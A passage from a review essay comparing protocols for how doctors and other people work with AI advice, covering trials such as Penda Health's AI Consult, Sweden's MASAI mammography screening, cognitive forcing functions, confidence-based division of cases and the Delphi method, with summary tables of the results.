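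For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer before showing it the doctor's. If the doctor also wrote down her own answer before seeing the AI's, the two first answers would be independent, which neither group in the trial by Everett and colleagues achieved.

### Radiologists who answer first

Writing down an answer first may also make doctors less willing to accept corrections. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, the radiologists decided which of 33 findings were present. An image-recognition system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged the likely ones. Eleven of the radiologists saw its output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their own decisions, which they could then change.

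| | AI shown at once | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Right when the AI was right, clearer findings | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong, clearer findings | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output followed it less, whether it was right or wrong. They later changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, which was about 5 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

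Overall accuracy barely differed, at 91 per cent for those who saw the AI at once and 90 per cent for those who answered before seeing it. The AI alone scored 94 per cent. These figures look high because only 7 per cent of the findings were present, so someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93 per cent.

In the last two rows, answering first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the groups were small and the gap between 62 and 66 per cent could be due to chance.

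When radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had seen its assessment from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion than those who had answered first. Radiologists who answered first may have been more confident in their answers. If so, answering first protects right answers but also makes a colleague less likely to catch a wrong one.

The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues revised their answers far more readily than the radiologists did, although they too had answered first. Their AI gave reasons and commented on their diagnoses, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence figures. The trials also differed in tasks and participants, so the contrast only suggests that the reasons and comments led to more revision.

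### Comments on clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested its AI tool, AI Consult, during real visits. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool uses GPT-4o to check the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read about. Red marks a serious concern that she has to acknowledge before continuing, although she can leave her decision unchanged. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's condition that she "would have missed on any other day".

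Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in 15 of the clinics (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of visits.

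| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 per cent, and the share with a treatment error from about 57 to 49 per cent.

The benefit seems to have depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. The tool ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts they would have received. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often ignoring them. Treatment errors fell by 4 per cent in the first month, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how their response to alerts compared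 with their colleagues'. Unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent of visits in the group with access and stayed at 40 per cent in the group without it. Penda had also made the tool faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

The panel's physicians found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, 54 per cent of those that ended yellow and 34 per cent of those that ended green. The colours were informative, but in about a third of the green visits the clinician and the AI had apparently both missed an error.

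The ratings measure the quality of care imperfectly. The panel saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes could seem to make fewer errors. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than they would have by chance. When Penda called patients eight days after their visits, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

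A second randomised trial measured patients' outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. The tool probably improves clinicians' documented decisions, but nobody has yet shown that patients recover better as a result. Treatment failure was rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

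Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28 per cent. This suggests that clinicians passed up many useful corrections even though the tool had interrupted them.

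The same review provides little evidence of how well clinicians catch the AI's errors, because the experts judged only 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate. It also leaves out cases where the AI should have objected but did not. A clinician who relies on the tool might stop checking when it shows a green mark.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to help radiologists read mammograms and to decide how many radiologists should read each one. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk. The radiologists could see the AI's assessment as they worked.

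The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of these procedures. The detection rates in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
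| Cancers found later, before the next screening or within two years, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women without more false alarms, and it cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The number of cancers that appeared later fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

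MASAI compares two complete procedures, so it can't show how often the radiologists and the AI corrected each other. Some of the extra cancers may be ones the AI marked and a radiologist would have missed. Radiologists may have found others because second readings were concentrated on high-risk images. The radiologists could also see the AI's assessment, so the trial has no independent human reading to show which correct judgments they gave up.

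*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. Images above a set AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. This resembles a conversation between a human and an AI after each has answered independently, though the discussion was among radiologists.

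According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), while the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The radiologist may therefore have caught some cancers that the AI missed, but the intervals overlap.

### Whether doctors keep their own skills

Doctors can catch an AI's mistakes only as long as they can still do the task without it. Sánchez reviews two studies of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In a randomised trial, software that marked suspicious spots raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But in the other study, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before they began using it routinely and 22.4 per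 cent afterwards. That study had no randomised comparison group, so something other than AI use may have caused the drop.

The first Penda study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the others. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out, although they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. The results may differ because Penda's clinicians had to make a decision before the AI commented on it, whereas the colonoscopy software marked suspicious spots while doctors were still looking.

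## Experiments that compare interaction protocols

Researchers have compared several rules for how people work with an AI, mostly outside medicine. One is to answer before the AI comments, as Penda's clinicians did. Many of these rules make people follow the AI less often, which helps them keep right answers when the AI is wrong but may also lead them to reject more good advice.

### Making people think first

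One reason to delay showing people an AI's answer is that it can anchor their judgment. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary swayed people's ratings more if they read it before user reviews than if they read it afterwards. The order didn't change how much the reviews swayed them. But ratings have no right answer, so the result can't show whether seeing the AI summary first makes people less accurate.

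In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them questions with right answers. Participants had to say which ingredient was highest in carbohydrates and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. In some versions of the task, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Each of these steps is a "cognitive forcing function", which interrupts quick judgments.

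People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64 per cent of the time when the suggestions appeared immediately and 48 per cent of the time when people faced a forcing function. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. Its second row can be calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
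| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, the forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. They seem to have cost some accuracy on the other questions, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. At these rates, a forcing function helps only if the AI is wrong on more than about a fifth of the questions. (For the veterinary radiologists who answered first, the corresponding figure was about a third.)

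Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the benefit may come from any pause that makes people think, and not specifically from giving their own answer first. Participants rated the versions with forcing functions as more complex. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. When the AI was wrong, their rate of fully correct answers, including the replacement, rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The rate among the others rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

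*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested similar hurdles with a language model. All 400 participants gave their own answer before they saw advice from GPT-4o, and the researchers had made half of that advice wrong. Some participants saw plain advice. Others saw a reminder to verify it, highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence, or an argument that left out the final answer. The table gives the results for logic questions from a law-school admission test, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

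| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two columns, and it did not do so when participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. A fixed reminder may also stop working once people get used to it. Leaving out the answer made people more resistant to wrong advice on both tasks, but they spent more time on the advice. In the bean task, the share of people who moved at all towards advice that would have helped them fell from 91 to 67 per cent.

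None of the hurdles significantly changed overall accuracy. Participants started with the right answer to only 36 per cent of the logic questions, so those who resisted wrong advice often kept a different wrong answer. Participants also gained more confidence after a bad decision about whether to follow the advice than after a good one.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's step-by-step plans and the resulting drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly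 from people who did neither. People who identified assumptions were the most accurate in the raw figures, but they were less accurate than people who did neither after adjustment for the task and participants' traits.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested whether thinking first helps people judge later questions without the AI. In the experiment, 552 US adults practised checking health claims. The AI gave its answer first in one group and presented the evidence first in another. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims without an AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first had no detectable advantage. However, the AI had always been right during practice, so nobody had practised catching its mistakes.

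Giving people more support for the AI's answer makes them more willing to follow it, the opposite effect from a hurdle. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw explanations and a breakdown of the AI's advice followed it more often when it was right (77 per cent, compared with 68 for plain advice) but overruled it less often when it was wrong (35 per cent, compared with 44). They were no better at telling good advice from bad.

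Citations may have an even larger effect on physicians. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians accepted 77 per cent of a model's useful corrections when they judged that a cited source supported them, and 34 per cent when they didn't. But when wrong advice seemed to have such support, physicians kept only 35 per cent of their right answers, compared with 92 per cent when it didn't. The comparison isn't randomised, and answers with convincing citations may have been more convincing in other ways too.

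### Choosing which cases people see

Hurdles and explanations apply to every question, but a protocol can instead show people the AI's view, or the question itself, only where this improves the result. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) developed a method for finding the best such policy and tested it on fact-checking.

Participants classified statements based on Wikipedia as true or false and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities.

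The method needs a curve, V(x), that gives people's accuracy when the AI shows them a probability x that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more probable answer, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for each one.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see it are right | AI alone is right |
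|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33 and 69 per cent. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide when it is confident and to leave the other cases, about 45 per cent of the statements, to people.

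The curve also shows how much to tell people about those cases. Suppose the AI gives half the statements in a group a probability of 40 per cent and the other half 60 per cent. People's accuracy is V(0.5) if they see only the average, and the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) if they see the exact figures. The estimated curve bends upwards at both ends, so the second accuracy is at least as high and showing the exact figures is best. This would not hold if people made much less effort whenever the AI seemed sure. They did spend less time on such statements, but the effect was too small to change the best policy.

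In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants. The AI alone would have been right on 73.3 per cent of the statements.

| Policy | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
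| AI decides if confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides if confident, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The curve had predicted all five results to within 1.6 percentage points. This supports the method's main assumption, that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The two policies that divide the cases were the most accurate and took less than half as much human time. Showing people the AI's probability for their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance; a probability near 50 per cent gives them very little information.

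The researchers also tested whether collecting a human judgment on every statement and combining it with the AI's would improve accuracy. They fitted a statistical rule that used both probabilities and was right 75.3 per cent of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best policy in the table. The rule did about as well as the AI alone when the AI was confident, and about as well as the person when the AI was unsure, so it added little to the benefit of dividing the cases by the AI's confidence.

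However, the people whose judgments went into the rule had already seen the AI's probability, so their judgments were not independent of it. They were also members of the public who stated a number without giving reasons. Experts who answered before seeing the AI's probability might add more. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test conversations.

Their best policy also leaves some of the AI's errors unchecked, which its average accuracy doesn't reflect. If the AI is 90 per cent sure of each statement in a set, it is wrong on a tenth of them, and nobody checks those statements.

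Better models leave less for people to do. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the AI alone was right on 86.4 per cent of a sample of the statements. From the original curve, the researchers predict that the best policy would still give people 14 per cent of the cases but would gain only 0.4 points. (Some of Sol's apparent mistakes aren't real. Of 20 that the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.)

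### Combining separate answers

One simple way to combine human and AI judgments statistically is to let the AI decide some cases and unaided people decide the rest. Other rules use both answers to the same question. Steyvers and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*, had people and image-recognition systems classify the same distorted photographs, then combined their answers and confidence. Combining a person with a system gave more accurate results than combining two people or two systems, because the person's and the system's errors were less alike.

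Zöller and colleagues (2025) found the same in medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* uses more than 40,000 physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases, along with diagnoses from five language models. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. When the models missed the right diagnosis, physicians often had it.

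Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, in *Effective but untrustworthy*, tested whether people judge more accurately with an AI whose errors are the opposite of their own. The 512 participants judged whether dark tiles covered more than half of an image, and most tended to overestimate the dark area. An AI that moderately underestimated it offset this bias, but on the difficult images people were right 73.8 per cent of the time with that AI and 75.7 per cent with an unbiased one. Participants also tended to trust an AI more if it shared their bias, so people who can choose their AI may pick one that repeats their mistakes.

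When people and an AI make different errors, combining their judgments helps only if there is a rule for deciding whom to follow. Jain and colleagues based such a rule on the AI's confidence when checking sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They measured confidence by running the AI many times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

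Xu and colleagues obtained almost no gain from this approach on a wider range of tasks with GPT-5-mini. Accuracy rose from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, but the study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7 per cent of the time and people were right 28.4 per cent. Low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone. Choosing the human answer whenever people were right and the model was wrong would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. But the model's confidence could not identify those questions, and on tests of deception it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

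Both teams also tried to help people with the questions the AI was unsure about. Jain and colleagues compared ten kinds of assistance. Showing raters the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. This helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made raters rely on the AI too much. But as raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

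Xu and colleagues instead showed people the model's two most likely answers, with an explanation for each. Human accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5 points on questions it had answered incorrectly, though the 5-point increase could be due to chance. People tended to anchor on the first answer, even when the second was right. Jain and colleagues' raters saw only evidence and still had to work out an answer, which may be why they did not simply adopt the AI's mistakes.

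### Private estimates, feedback and revision

The Delphi method lets people learn from each other while keeping their first judgments separate. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts without a meeting.

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate, sometimes with reasons.
2. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the estimates without names.
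3. Each expert privately revises their estimate. The group may repeat these steps, and the coordinator then takes the average or median.

Anonymity means that nobody defers to the most senior or most confident person. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple combination of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't measure how large the improvements were.

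The experiments by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues followed nearly the same steps. They suggest that revision makes a group's average more accurate only when people closer to the truth revise less. The same should hold for Delphi.

Everett and colleagues' AI-second procedure resembles a Delphi round with one physician and one AI, except that the AI saw the physician's answer before giving its own. With only two participants, the physician also knew which answer came from the AI. In a larger panel, the coordinator could include the AI's estimate without labeling it. That might make people more willing to question the estimate, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

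### The protocols side by side

In the table, arrows point from the comparison condition to the protocol. "Overall" marks effects that the researchers did not split by whether the AI was right. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the protocols by these figures.

| Protocol | What stays independent | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or answer before seeing the AI (Buçinca and colleagues) | The person's first answer, in one of three versions | People right: 72% → 67% | People right: 8% → 27% | More complex to use |
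| Radiologist answers first (Fogliato and colleagues) | The radiologist's first answer | Radiologists right: 96% → 94% | Radiologists right: 62% → 66% | Few later revisions |
| Argument without the answer (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | The person's first answer | Advice followed: 66% → 58% | Advice resisted: 44% → 63% | More time per question |
| AI decides when confident (Agarwal and colleagues) | The AI's answers, and people's if they don't see its probability | Its confident right answers stand | Nobody checks its confident mistakes | Human time falls by more than half |
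| People judge uncertain cases from evidence alone (Jain and colleagues) | The AI's verdict, which people don't see | More accurate | No harm | Benefit fades with practice |
| Combined separate diagnoses (Zöller and colleagues) | Both sides' answers | Overall: better than physicians or models alone | – | No exchange of reasons |
| Delphi, without an AI (Rowe and Wright) | Everyone's first estimate | Overall: usually better than averaging | – | Several rounds and a coordinator |
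| Doctor uses a chatbot freely (Goh and colleagues) | Nothing guaranteed | Overall score: 74% → 76% | – | Doctors must write good prompts |
| AI analyses the case first (Everett and colleagues) | The AI's analysis | Overall score: 75% → 85% | – | No independent answer from the doctor |
| Doctor first, then the AI (Everett and colleagues) | The doctor's first answer | Overall score: 75% → 82% | – | The AI often repeats the doctor's diagnoses |
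| AI hears that the doctor is unsure (Lopez and colleagues) | More of the AI's own analysis | Misleading notes do less damage | Expert notes still help | Dangerous suggestions still get through |
| Alerts after a clinician's decision (Korom and colleagues) | The clinician's decision | Overall: 16% fewer diagnostic errors | – | Clinicians ignore many alerts |
| AI guides mammogram reading (MASAI) | Nothing guaranteed | Overall cancers found per 1,000: 5.0 → 6.4 | – | Readings fall by 44% |
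| Discussion fact by fact (Ma and colleagues) | The person's first ratings | AI followed: 71% → 68% | AI followed: 65% → 47% | A long exchange for each decision |
| AI moderates without answering (Córdova and colleagues; Alsobay and colleagues) | Members' first preferences | Overall: groups right 33% → 57% in one study, 31% → 23% in the other | – | More messages to read |
| Debate instead of one advocate (Carro and colleagues) | The judge's first answer | Wrong answers corrected: 41% → 35% | Right answers abandoned: 44% → 16% | Judges must follow both sides |
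| Votes weighted by confidence (Carro and colleagues) | The judges' separate verdicts | Overall: groups right 62.5% → 65.3% | – | Several judges per question |
| Arguments for both answers before a chat (Recchia and colleagues) | The person's first answer | People less inclined to follow the AI | People more accurate | More to read |
| Outcome feedback (Jones and colleagues) | The person's first answer | – | Right answers abandoned: 48% → 21% after a bad record, 38% → 67% after a good one | Someone must know the answers |
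| AI told to be accurate (Costello and colleagues) | The person's first rating | Fall in belief when it argues against a theory: 12.9 → 11.0 points | Rise in belief when it argues for one: 11.9 → 4.6 points | The AI can still mislead with selected facts |
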